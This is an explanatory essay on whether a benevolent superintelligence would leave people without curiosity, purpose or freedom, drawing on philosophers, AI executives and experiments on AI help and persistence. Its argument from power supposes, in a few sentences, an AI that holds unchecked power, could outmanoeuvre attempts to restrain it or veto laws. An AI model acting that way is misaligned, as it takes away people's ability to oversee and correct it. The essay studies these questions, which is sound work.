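# Human curiosity, purpose and freedom under a superior AI

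## What the worry is and what its premises are

Most public fear of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about harm, such as lost jobs, misuse, or machines that turn on their builders. A less common worry is that AI could succeed, treating people well and meeting all their material needs, and still leave them with nothing worth finding out or making, under the control of something they could neither understand nor overrule. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, voiced this worry in a 2023 podcast interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity. If it did not, he said, it would still reduce humanity to a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent and "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches".

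The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, takes the remark to cover even a "gentle" superintelligence. "Gentle" is Lederman's word, but the reading is fair, since Hofstadter was describing the case in which people survive. Hofstadter made much the same distinction in an earlier interview, Quartz's *Q&A*, where he was not frightened by computers that aid human thought but was frightened by ones that far surpass it.

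In 2023 Hofstadter said that chatbots still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. Three years later AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which recounts both results, says this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), expects that if the trend holds, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026),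 in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts it, because he does not see how optimising towards a set objective could produce a new concept such as calculus or evolution. The worry does not depend on who is right about the date. Lederman says his own dread would be the same if human redundancy were two hundred years off.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A friendly AI is a superintelligence that is well disposed towards people, whether or not they can control it.

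Curiosity is the desire to know or understand something, partly for its own sake. To understand something is to grasp why it is so and to be able to reason with it. A person can know that something is so, because a reliable source told them, without understanding why. Mathematicians were in this position after the Riemann proof, which came as 17 million lines of computer code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, remarked in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that they knew the proof was correct but not what the proof was. Klainerman gives an older example. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by tracing the solvability of an equation to the symmetries among its solutions, and mathematicians went on to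 use his explanation throughout algebra.

Purpose is an aim that gives a person reason to act and organises part of a life. Meaning in life is whatever makes a life significant or worthwhile, and purpose is one possible source of it. Lederman tells the story of William Shanks, who in 1873 calculated π by hand to 707 digits but made a mistake at the 527th, so that almost 200 of them were wrong. Shanks also spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the prime numbers up to 110,000, calculating in the morning and checking in the afternoon. By the 1940s a machine could have made the table in a day. Shanks clearly had a purpose, but it is much less clear whether the table made his life significant. Conversely, an old woman might have finished with projects altogether, yet her days with the people she loves might be as worthwhile as any she has had.

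Purpose in this sense belongs to individual people, and humanity as a whole may never have had one. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo what humanity would be for once AI had made its work unimportant, Kokotajlo said he did not know, and asked what Douthat would call its purpose now. According to the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds, both men seemed to treat labour as a major source of purpose. This assumption concerns where individual people get their aims, and it may be wrong for many of them.

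### The argument from purpose

The fear for curiosity and purpose can be set out in five steps.

1. People have a basic need to understand things and to create things.
2. They meet that need only if their own inquiry and making count for something.
3. A superintelligence would get everywhere first and do everything better, and human inquiry and making would then count for nothing.
4. So the need would go unmet.
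5. Purpose rests on that need, and so purpose would go with it.

The argument works only if its second and third steps use "count for something" in the same sense. Suppose it means being first. Lederman makes a good case for this reading before rejecting it. He argues that discoveries are a scarce resource, and that nobody can be the first to see a territory someone has already seen. The third step is then nearly true by definition, but the second becomes very demanding, since hardly anyone who has enjoyed learning geometry or building a table was first at anything.

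Inquiry might instead count if it makes a difference to the person doing it. On this reading, the second step is modest and believable, but the third looks false. Readers still have to work through a machine's proof to understand it, and that work still changes what they understand. A third reading, on which inquiry counts if it is useful to others, falls somewhere in between. It makes the third step true only if people have no practical use at all for one another's efforts.

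On another reading, which gives Hofstadter's remark its force, the worry is that people would no longer understand the work being done. Lederman describes himself as a philosopher working in a backwater and no star player, but says he understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge. People can be part of such an effort without being first to a discovery or contributing much, but they do have to be able to follow it. If a superintelligence's work were as alien to people as human work is to a roach, that kind of participation would end, however kindly the AI behaved.

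The argument looks most plausible when its third step is about comprehension. Whether it holds then depends largely on how much of its knowledge a superintelligence could teach people. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* offers a hopeful thought experiment in which aliens land with every scientific answer. Learning what they knew might take generations, and the amount of interesting work might even grow. The neuroscientist Kim Dae-shik, in *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, imagines results that people could not comprehend after centuries of study, and people who have become "pets receiving conclusions". Neither writer can know which would happen, and some results could easily be teachable while others were not.

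The fifth step needs separate support, because even if the need to understand and create went unmet, people could still find purpose in raising children, practising a religion or looking after friends. When pressed on what he would teach his own children, Kokotajlo named wisdom and virtue, which he thinks are good in themselves. Losing inquiry and creative work could therefore be serious without leaving people with no purpose. It would be hardest on people like Lederman, who learned early to organise their lives around discovery.

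A related fear is that people would stop wanting to know things. In the student essay *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, Liu (2026) argues that learning begins to feel unnecessary when AI can produce competent analysis in seconds. If that is right, the need described in the first step would fade, and people might not miss it. Experiments can provide evidence about this prediction of behaviour, but they cannot show whether a person's inquiry still has value after a machine has completed the same inquiry.

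### The argument from power

The fear of living at the mercy of something people built has a different structure.

1. A far more capable AI would hold power over people that people could not check.
2. Living under such power is bad, even when its holder uses it kindly.
3. People should not bring a bad condition on themselves if they can avoid it.
4. So they should not create such an AI, or hand their decisions over to it.

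Kim's reason for taking the first step seriously is that a machine that replaces judgment takes over choices that earlier tools left to people. Cars and telescopes exceed human speed and sight, but people still choose where to drive and where to point the telescope. Greater capability doesn't by itself bring power, though, since a chess grandmaster has no power over the players she beats. Getting from capability to power requires a further claim, perhaps that people would defer to a system that was always right, or that it could outmanoeuvre any attempt to restrain it.

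The second step is the argument's main philosophical claim, that domination, meaning subjection to a power one does not control, is bad whether or not the power ever interferes. The third step is too strong as it stands. People often accept bad conditions for the sake of something better, as patients do with surgery. If a friendly AI would cure most diseases, the argument shows at most that the cures would come with something bad, and someone who wants the prohibition has to show that the domination is bad enough to outweigh the cures.

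Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, also sets out a case for the opposite conclusion, which he calls "the lure of surrender", before rejecting it. On this view, if AI became better than people at almost everything, holding it back could look like parochial selfishness. Humanity's record in charge is poor, and giving up the burden would be a relief. Stewart rejects this case on the ground that only creatures with a central nervous system can feel suffering, and so only they can have an ethics that is reliable over time. This is a reason to doubt that a friendly AI is possible. The argument from power is meant for people who accept that the AI is friendly and still do not want to live under it, and Stewart's reason does not help them.

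The arguments about purpose and freedom are independent. An obedient machine that answered every question but never acted on its own would raise the worry about purpose while leaving people in charge. An AI that did no science but could veto any law would raise the worry about freedom while leaving people discoveries to make. A remedy for one problem can even make the other worse. If a superintelligence withheld its results so that people could keep making discoveries, those discoveries would be real, but people could make them only because the AI allowed it.

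### The assumption of a good outcome

Both arguments are most interesting if we assume that the AI is benevolent and that everyone shares in the abundance it creates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this assumption in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what happens if things go right. He calls the resulting world "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical end requires human effort. The assumption isolates the question of purpose and freedom, because if the AI were hostile, or its owners kept the proceeds, people would have obvious grounds for complaint without any theory of either.

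The worry assumes that AI turns out well, without predicting that it will. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his hopeful picture was of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and that it is deeply unclear whether present societies are mature enough to get there. The assumption also leaves out how people would divide the wealth. A reader of Lederman's essay objected that AI might leave many people too worried about food, shelter and safety to wonder about meaning. Lederman agreed and called these practical questions more important, but explained that he had set them aside to ask whether life would be good even in the best case. The assumption leaves out the transition too, although a person who loses a profession at fifty is in a different position from a grandchild who never expected to have one.

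"Well disposed" could describe an AI that wants people to be comfortable, or one that wants their lives to go well in every respect, including purpose and freedom. The second kind would have some reason not to do everything it could. The third step of the argument from purpose therefore does not follow from capability alone. Even if a superintelligence could achieve everything before people did, it might choose not to.

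### The optimists' short reply

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both answered the worry about purpose with a comparison from history. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and would have expected a well-fed technological society to have no purpose. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would say that many people today have fake jobs and are just playing games. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important and satisfying to the people who do them.

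The comparisons do show that people are poor judges of what their descendants will care about, so if a future looks empty to us now, that is only weak evidence that it would be empty to live in. Amodei claims little more than this. He uses the example of hunter-gatherers to show why the answer is hard to predict, and admits that he has no clear answers.

Past changes in work do not show that the third step of the argument from purpose is false. When farming replaced hunting, and factories and offices replaced most farming, people moved from one kind of work that others depended on to another. History has no example of people moving to a world without such work. A farmer from the past would be wrong to think a hospital accountant idle, because he cannot see the long chain connecting the accounts to a patient's recovery. The accountant can answer him by pointing to that chain. Someone with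 a job in a post-instrumental world could not give that answer, because nothing practical would depend on the job. They would have only the feeling that it was important.

Altman seems to have felt the difficulty. In a later interview, quoted in ArnoldIT's *OpenAI Explains the Valueless Job* (2025), he said that the farmer left him "a little less worried" but "more worried in some other ways", because a farmer does something people really need. Today's jobs might be less real than the farmer's but still much more real than future ones. According to Futurism's *Altman Reality*, he answered by betting that human drives will stay the same and that people will find plenty to do. They probably would, but the worry was never that people would be idle.

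Amodei has a better reply, which does not depend on the hunter-gatherers. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. He can spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain without caring that someone else is faster, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. This directly challenges the second step, at least if counting means being the best. It is less convincing about work. A mediocre doctor has patients partly because the best doctor has limited time, and a superintelligence might not have that limit. Amodei accepts the economic part of this objection, since he expects AI in the long run to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer keeps people employed. The rest of his case depends on whether pursuits like biking and friendship can give people the meaning they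 now get from doing work that others need.

Neither man's comparison addresses the argument from power. Altman recommends keeping superintelligence from becoming too concentrated in any person, company or country. That would protect people from one another, but everyone could have equal access to a superintelligence and still be unable to overrule it.

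## Curiosity when answers are cheap

In the first step of the argument from purpose, curiosity is a basic need. This is hard to reconcile with the related fear that people would stop wanting to know things. Cheap food has not ended appetite, so if curiosity were a need like hunger, easy answers should not end curiosity either. If they could, people would be able to lose their curiosity without much distress, which is not usually true of basic needs.

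### What an answer does to curiosity

Loewenstein (1994) proposed in *The psychology of curiosity* that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in what they know or understand. He wanted to explain features of curiosity that earlier theories had overlooked: it is intense but soon passes, it goes with impulsive behaviour, and satisfying it is often disappointing. For example, someone might interrupt dinner to look up an actor's name and feel little on finding it.

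Twenty years later, Golman and Loewenstein (2014) turned the idea into a mathematical theory in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*. A person may know the answer to a question, be aware of the question without knowing the answer, or never have thought of the question. Only a person in the second position is curious about it. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no wish to know how they are distributed.

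Golman and Loewenstein measure a person's uncertainty about a question by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers, where p is the probability the person gives to each. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely answers give an entropy of 2, two give 1, and certainty gives 0. The theory assumes that people dislike entropy in itself, so a curious person values an answer even when they can do nothing with it. It treats usefulness as a separate motive, along with the wish to think about pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones. That wish can outweigh curiosity, as when people turn down free medical tests because they do not want to dwell on the result.

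On this theory, an answer ends curiosity about a question only for a person who has learned it. Libraries have long held more answers than anyone could read, and a superintelligence that knew everything would likewise leave each person's gaps in knowledge open until that person asked. It might even make people more aware of those gaps. Golman and Loewenstein suggest that a question is more salient to someone who believes it has a knowable answer, and more salient still if the people around them know the answer and they don't. Knowing that a machine has the answer could have a similar effect.

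The danger to curiosity comes before anyone asks a question, when people fail to notice that there is something they do not know. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that curiosity is weak both in people who have no clue about an answer and in people who are already sure of it. A machine that answered everything could push people towards either extreme. Its fluent explanations might convince them that they had mastered a subject and had nothing further to ask. Results as far beyond human comprehension as Hofstadter imagines might leave them without the partial understanding that curiosity seems to require. Desvaux and colleagues worry mainly about the false sense of mastery, which they expect current chatbots to encourage by stating things confidently whether or not they are true.

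### Whether curiosity is a basic need

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which distinguishes what people need from what they want. A basic psychological need is something people must have to do well, so going without it harms them whatever they want, just as a lack of vitamin C harms a sailor who has never heard of it. The theory lists three such needs: autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own; competence, the sense of being effective at what one does; and relatedness, the sense of being connected to other people.

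Psychologists usually class curiosity as a form of intrinsic motivation, which *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* defines as engaging in learning for its own sake, out of interest or pleasure. In self-determination theory, intrinsic motivation is not one of the three needs, but people are more likely to feel it when those needs are met.

Curiosity also does badly by the standard of the sailor and the vitamin, at least if Loewenstein is right about what it is. The deprivation he describes starts only when a person notices a gap in their knowledge. Someone who never wonders how beetles fly is no worse off for not knowing, and the discomfort of an unanswered question goes away when something distracts the person from it. The case for a general need to learn is stronger. A person shut away with nothing new to learn would almost certainly suffer, whether or not they could name a question they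 wanted answered. But they would also have nothing to choose and nothing to get better at, so the needs for autonomy and competence might explain the suffering without a fourth need.

The first step of the argument from purpose is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form. People need to feel competent and to act by their own choice, and some meet both needs mainly through inquiry. A cook or a football coach can meet the same needs without discovering anything. Losing inquiry would then leave these needs unmet only in people who had no other way to meet them.

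On this view, the effect of an AI that answers questions depends on what it does to a person's sense of competence and control, and it could help as well as harm. In *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, primary school pupils who read science texts with the help of generative AI became more motivated to read than pupils who did the traditional activity. The researchers attributed the gain to the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, since the AI offered personal guidance, made the texts easier to understand and generated peer discussions. However, the study covered only one grade in one school and was not fully randomised. *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?*, a review of research on college students learning English, found that ChatGPT met the needs for autonomy and competence fairly consistently, but the results for relatedness were mixed. In one study of 24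 learners, some felt they had a companion and others felt detached because they dealt less with people. All these students used AI within a designed course, which is probably better for motivation than using it alone to get answers.

### Why curiosity could outlast its usefulness

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, explains why people value knowledge for more than its usefulness. If they didn't, they would have little reason to stay curious once a machine could do everything for them. The article argues that an AI, by contrast, probably would not need to be curious. A mind could instead estimate how useful a piece of information was likely to be, which decision theorists call the value of information, and seek out only what was worth the effort.

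Evolution gave people a delight in finding things out rather than that calculation. Creatures that poked at unfamiliar things tended to learn something that helped them later, often in ways they could not have foreseen. That benefit explains why the delight evolved, but the delight is now a motive by itself. A person who sees a discoloured patch of ground may dig it up just to see what is there. As *The demand for and avoidance of information* points out, people want to know many things that have no practical use to them, and several experiments have found that they will make real sacrifices to find out.

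Curiosity is comparable to the taste for sugar, which evolved when calories were scarce and persists now that they are plentiful. Natural selection works far too slowly to remove a drive within a few generations of its becoming useless, so there is good reason to think people would go on enjoying discovery long after nobody needed them to discover anything.

This supports the survival of curiosity better than that of serious inquiry. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* mentions that people were long content to explain lightning by an angry Thor, and that students who learn the real explanation often find the mathematics boring. The pleasure of finding things out evolved before science existed, and gossip, detective stories and puzzle games satisfy it very well. The comparison with sugar isn't entirely comforting either, since people kept their appetite for it and many now eat badly. A superintelligence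 could supply endless small mysteries, each with its solution ready. People might then be as curious as ever but rarely stay with one question for a month.

### How cheap answers could change what people ask

Ilya Monosov, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has set out in mathematical form how that might happen and how it might not. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, treats asking a question as a choice, in which a person weighs what the answer offers now against its cost, its later benefits and the advantages of not knowing yet. The value of a question to a person is

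V = ψI − λC + τL − φO

Here I is the immediate value of reducing uncertainty, and C is the effort, time and attention that asking takes. L is the long-horizon value, which the person can gain only by answering the further questions that this one raises. O is the value of leaving the question open for now. The Greek letters are weights for how much the person cares about each term. All four terms are expectations, since nobody knows before asking what an answer will be worth.

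Looking up who won last night's chess tournament is nearly all I, because it settles the matter at once and takes almost no effort. A hard homework problem has a high C but may also have a high L. A benefit that depends on this one answer alone belongs under I rather than L, even if it arrives years later. O covers cases such as a scientist who puts off settling a promising hypothesis to run a more informative experiment, or someone who would rather not learn the result of a genetic test.

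The size of L depends on what Monosov calls generativity, the number g of new gaps that an answer opens relative to what the person already knows. The person's own long-horizon return is a constant plus ρg, where ρ converts new gaps into expected future benefit. A trivia answer opens almost no new gaps, while a surprising measurement can start a research programme.

Generativity is also a reason to doubt that people would run out of questions. Monosov takes the idea from the psychologist Kou Murayama, who modelled knowledge as a network in which each item connects to a fixed fraction of the others and a learner picks up items at random. In that model, the number of open gaps rises until the learner knows half of everything, then falls. If we count each connection between a known and an unknown item as a gap, the number of gaps is proportional to the number of known-unknown pairs. In a network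 of 100 items, there are 900 such pairs when 10 items are known, 2,500 when 50 are known, and 900 again when 90 are known. No one is close to knowing half of what there is to know, so a person who kept learning from a superintelligence could expect to have more and more questions throughout their life.

A cheaper way of getting answers first changes the terms of the equation, mainly by lowering C. Monosov's further suggestion is that over a longer period it may change the weights. The model keeps a running average, X, of the questions a person has recently resolved, recording how costly, quick, informative, generative and reusable they were:

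X(t) = γX(t−1) + (1−γ)x(t)

In this formula, x(t) describes the latest questions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly older experience fades. The weights then drift in a direction that depends on X and on the surroundings, including the available tools and other people's questions. Monosov thinks reinforcement learning is one plausible mechanism, in which each quick answer acts as a small reward that makes the person more likely to seek another.

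The drift can go in more than one direction. In what Monosov calls a habituation regime, a person's own recent experience matters most. They get used to quick answers and lose their tolerance for effort, so λ and ψ rise while τ falls. In an abundance regime, the surroundings matter more. Nearly every question takes so little effort to answer that effort no longer feels scarce. λ falls because a person who has hardly used any effort has enough left for the occasional hard question. ψ rises and τ falls, as in the habituation regime.

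An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person is choosing between an easy question and a frontier question, which is difficult but might lead to discoveries. The example leaves out O.

| Weights | Cheap question (I = 3, C = 1, L = 0) | Frontier question (I = 1, C = 4, L = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: ψ = λ = τ = 1 | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 − 4 + 6 = 3 |
| After habituation: ψ = 1.2, λ = 1.3, τ = 0.7 | 3.6 − 1.3 + 0 = 2.3 | 1.2 − 5.2 + 4.2 = 0.2 |
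| Under abundance: ψ = 1.2, λ = 0.2, τ = 0.7 | 3.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 3.4 | 1.2 − 0.8 + 4.2 = 4.6 |

At the start, the person picks the frontier question. After habituation, they pick the easy question, mainly because the frontier question's value falls by 2.8, which leaves it barely worth asking. The easy question's value rises by only 0.3. Under abundance, the person cares as much about quick resolution and as little about the long run as they do under habituation, but they still pick the frontier question because the effort it takes hardly matters anymore.

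The happier result depends on a steep fall in λ. With ψ at 1.2 and τ at 0.7, the frontier question wins only if λ is below 0.6. If λ fell only to 0.8, the easily answered question would still lead by 2.8 to 2.2. So the model predicts no single outcome, and Monosov says explicitly that making answers easier to get need not degrade curiosity. τ might not fall at all if people spent the time they saved on harder problems, or if the easy answers opened new gaps in what they knew. Two people could ask the same number of questions a day while their weights drifted in opposite directions. Whether real people's weights drift this way is still unknown, and the model is best read as a list of things to measure.

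Monosov also extends the model to groups. Its index of how much useful knowledge a group produces multiplies the volume of inquiry, how evenly that inquiry is spread over topics, and the share that goes to frontier questions, each raised to some power. If the powers are equal, a population that asked twice as many questions but cut the frontier share by more than half would score lower, unless it also spread them more evenly over topics. Heavy chatbot use by itself is therefore poor evidence that curiosity is thriving.

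A superintelligence would affect two terms in the group version much more than the rest: the reward for adding something new to the shared stock of knowledge and the penalty for duplicating what is already there. If a superintelligence had filled the stock with everything people might find out, the reward would be zero for every question, leaving only the penalty. A question's generativity for an individual would not change, because Monosov measures it against what that person knows. People who ask questions for their own benefit would therefore have as much reason to ask as before, but those who ask in order to contribute would have much less. Mathematicians who report losing their motivation as machines overtake them may be in the second group.

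### When the help is taken away

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, tested what happens when people get used to AI help and then have to work without it. They ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants in all. The tasks were ordinary office writing, such as a Facebook post, an email or a performance review of a subordinate, according to Braun's (2025) Fortune article, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone.

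People did better work with ChatGPT, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which they did alone. After the switch, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Braun. They also felt more in control, so the drop in motivation is hard to explain by a loss of autonomy. Wu and colleagues think AI makes people feel disconnected from their tasks, which may well be true of the part they did with ChatGPT. Contrast could explain the rest, since writing an email from scratch is tedious for someone who has just watched a machine produce one.

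If contrast causes the drop, people who have always had AI available would never experience it. But it might affect anyone who chose to do something unaided for pleasure, and in a post-instrumental world all human inquiry would have to be done that way. The participants were not doing anything for pleasure, though. Few people are curious about performance reviews, so boredom with one tells us little about whether people would get bored with a subject that does interest them, such as astronomy.

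Whether people keep trying is a slightly closer measure of curiosity. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot the solutions, so participants could get the right answer with a one-word request. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

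The second trial repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the averages for the final three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI help / no AI | Skipped: earlier AI help / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
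| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The large gap in the first trial is hard to trust. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people could pass this test if they had the chatbot. This test and a simple attention check removed about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The AI group probably kept more weak students, who then did badly without the chatbot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and fixed it in the second trial by testing everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. Exclusions were then almost equal, at around 12% in each group.

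With that repair, the difference in solving shrank to six percentage points but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have arisen by chance. The third trial did find a significant difference in skipping, with a fairly small sample. Skipping is the better measure of motivation, because people who let a chatbot do 11 problems for them had less practice than people who did all 11, and would probably solve fewer afterwards even if they tried just as hard.

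In the second trial, how well people did without the chatbot varied with how they had used it. Of those who had it, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, and 27% said they asked for hints or clarification. Working alone, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. A further 12% said they ignored the chatbot, and they did best, solving 89%.

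People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't establish that taking answers destroys persistence or that taking hints protects it. Those who asked for answers may have wanted to finish quickly from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, which is slight evidence against this, but the pretest's three easy problems can't reveal much about patience. Liu and colleagues say the comparison may not be causal. They suggest that a chatbot that withheld answers might preserve persistence, but they call this idea tentative and an important question for later work.

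They offer two explanations of why persistence might fall. The first resembles the contrast effect. After getting answers in seconds, people expect problems to take seconds, so ordinary effort feels excessive. The second is that people who never struggle with a problem never find out what they are capable of. Both effects would get worse with repetition. If asking for an answer makes the next unaided problem feel harder, the person has more reason to ask again, much as in Monosov's habituation regime. Fifteen minutes is too short to tell whether this happens.

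### Noticing that one does not know

Curiosity begins with noticing a gap in one's knowledge, so it matters whether people still notice such gaps when they have an AI available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put six questions to 3,132 people across five experiments. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are hard to find in online text and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered the questions incorrectly almost every time.

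In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could choose to consult it. A repeat of the experiment with pre-recorded AI answers gave 44% and 3%. In the experiment that also asked about confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, however, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with AI only 9.2%, so some people with AI must have given up correct answers of their own for the AI's wrong ones.

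The researchers then offered ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Announcing this only once, at the start, made no reliable difference to how often people declined to answer. When the researchers repeated it before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and people without it declined 41% of the time instead of 32%. Those with AI also consulted it somewhat less often and were right more often, 16% of the time instead of 11%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results, and people again rarely declined, doing so 1% of the time without money at stake and 7% with it.

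Participants may have been relying sensibly on a good tool, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot have been, because the advice was wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked questions on which the AI would fail, and a person who has usually found such systems reliable has reason to believe one and to feel confident. The experiments establish that an available answer very nearly stops people from saying that they do not know, and that small payments bring back only a little of the habit. This partial recovery suggests that people could still judge for themselves but were less inclined to. They would be even less inclined if little depended on whether any human was right.

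A superintelligence would seldom be wrong about turtles, so most of the gaps in their knowledge that people stopped noticing would have been filled. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people admit ignorance as rarely when the advice is usually correct. With mostly correct answers, the worry for curiosity would be less about error than about shallow understanding. Someone who has received a correct answer may think they understand the subject and not see that there is more to ask.

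### Longer studies and direct measures

Experiments that last a few minutes are good at separating cause from coincidence, because the researchers decide who gets AI. They cannot show whether the effects build up over years or wear off by the evening. They also reveal little about curiosity, because the participants did not choose the questions. A man who skips a fraction problem, knowing he will get his three dollars anyway, may spend the evening reading about the Ottoman navy. To find out whether AI had changed that, researchers would have to alter the kinds of question people ask and then record which kinds they choose over the following days. Monosov proposes such an experiment.

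The longer studies are mostly about students' motivation, and many report that AI raises it. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes interventions of 8, 10 and 12 weeks in which language learners who used Duolingo and similar tools became more motivated. Wu and colleagues found a drop instead, but they measured something different. Their office workers reported boredom after losing a tool that had done the job for them, while the language learners were using a tool built to teach them.

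Some of the gain may come from novelty. *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?* covers a study of 69 learners whose motivation rose significantly after the intervention but had declined by a later test. Researchers also do not always separate interest in a subject from interest in the new machine. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity*, a study of Chinese students, deliberately counts both as intrinsic motivation. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a student can be fascinated by a chatbot without caring about the chemistry it is explaining. Twelve weeks is also too short to test the fear, which is about what happens to people who have never lived without such a machine.

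Desvaux and colleagues call the research on language models in education thin and say that much of their own analysis extrapolates from studies of search engines and learning. They cite preliminary results in which 13- and 14-year-olds with high confidence in chatbots often accepted the first answer and stopped exploring. We would expect this if an early answer keeps students from noticing what they still don't know, but incurious teenagers may also trust chatbots more.

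Machines can also make children ask more questions. In one experiment that Desvaux and colleagues describe, a digital agent gave primary school pupils a short text about living conditions on Mars, then a clue to something the text had left out, such as "using powerful spaceships". It asked them to turn the clue into a question. Afterwards the children were better at asking such questions without help. In another experiment, children explored more freely and sought out more uncertainty when they worked beside a robot that made guesses and showed enthusiasm for learning than when the robot showed no curiosity. Experts used to need a long time to write thousands of good clues, but language models can now write clues that work about as well. Not all the benefits last. One training programme made children better at telling what they knew from what they didn't, but the improvement had disappeared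 by a later test.

Adults' conversations with chatbots show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) analysed four public collections of conversations. They separated questions that invite thought, such as what assumptions a user is making, from questions that move the task along, such as what format the user wants. Only 17–28% of the assistants' questions invited thought. The researchers paired each of these with an ordinary question from the same type of model on the same broad topic, and compared what users wrote next. In the three collections of real chatbot conversations, users' replies were curious 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more often after a question that invited thought. In the fourth, where people had written the assistant's side, the difference was 1.5 points.

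These are associations, and users who were already thinking hard may have drawn better questions out of the chatbot. Another language model judged which replies counted as curious, although its verdicts agreed with human judges' about 90% of the time. People did not ask more questions overall when the chatbot asked thoughtful ones, and in one collection they asked slightly fewer, but their replies were longer and contained more reasoning. If the chatbot caused even part of this, how curious people remain will depend partly on whether the systems they use are built to ask them questions.

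## Whether discovery has to be one's own

People could stay curious and still see no point in working out what a machine had already worked out. On one reading of the argument from purpose, their inquiry would be worthwhile only if they were the first or the best at it. But a discovery can bring four different goods: being first, finding something out for oneself, understanding it, and having the result.

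Being the first to discover something, working it out for oneself, understanding it and being able to use it are different things. A girl who proves Pythagoras's theorem unaided has worked it out for herself, understands it and can use it, but others proved it more than two thousand years ago. Her friend who follows the proof in a textbook also understands the theorem and can use it. A builder who copies the formula from a chart has only the result, which is all he needs to square a corner. Someone could also be the first to notice that a mould kills bacteria without understanding how it does so.

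If a superintelligence reached every truth before people did, no person could be the first to discover anything, though everyone could have the results. It is harder to say how this would affect finding things out for oneself and understanding them.

### Lederman's argument about discovery

Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, and he begins with the strongest argument for dreading superior AI. Discoveries are scarce, so if machines made all the remaining ones, there would be no room for human lives devoted to discovery. If discovery is valuable in its own right, it could be that nothing the machines gave people in return would make up for that loss.

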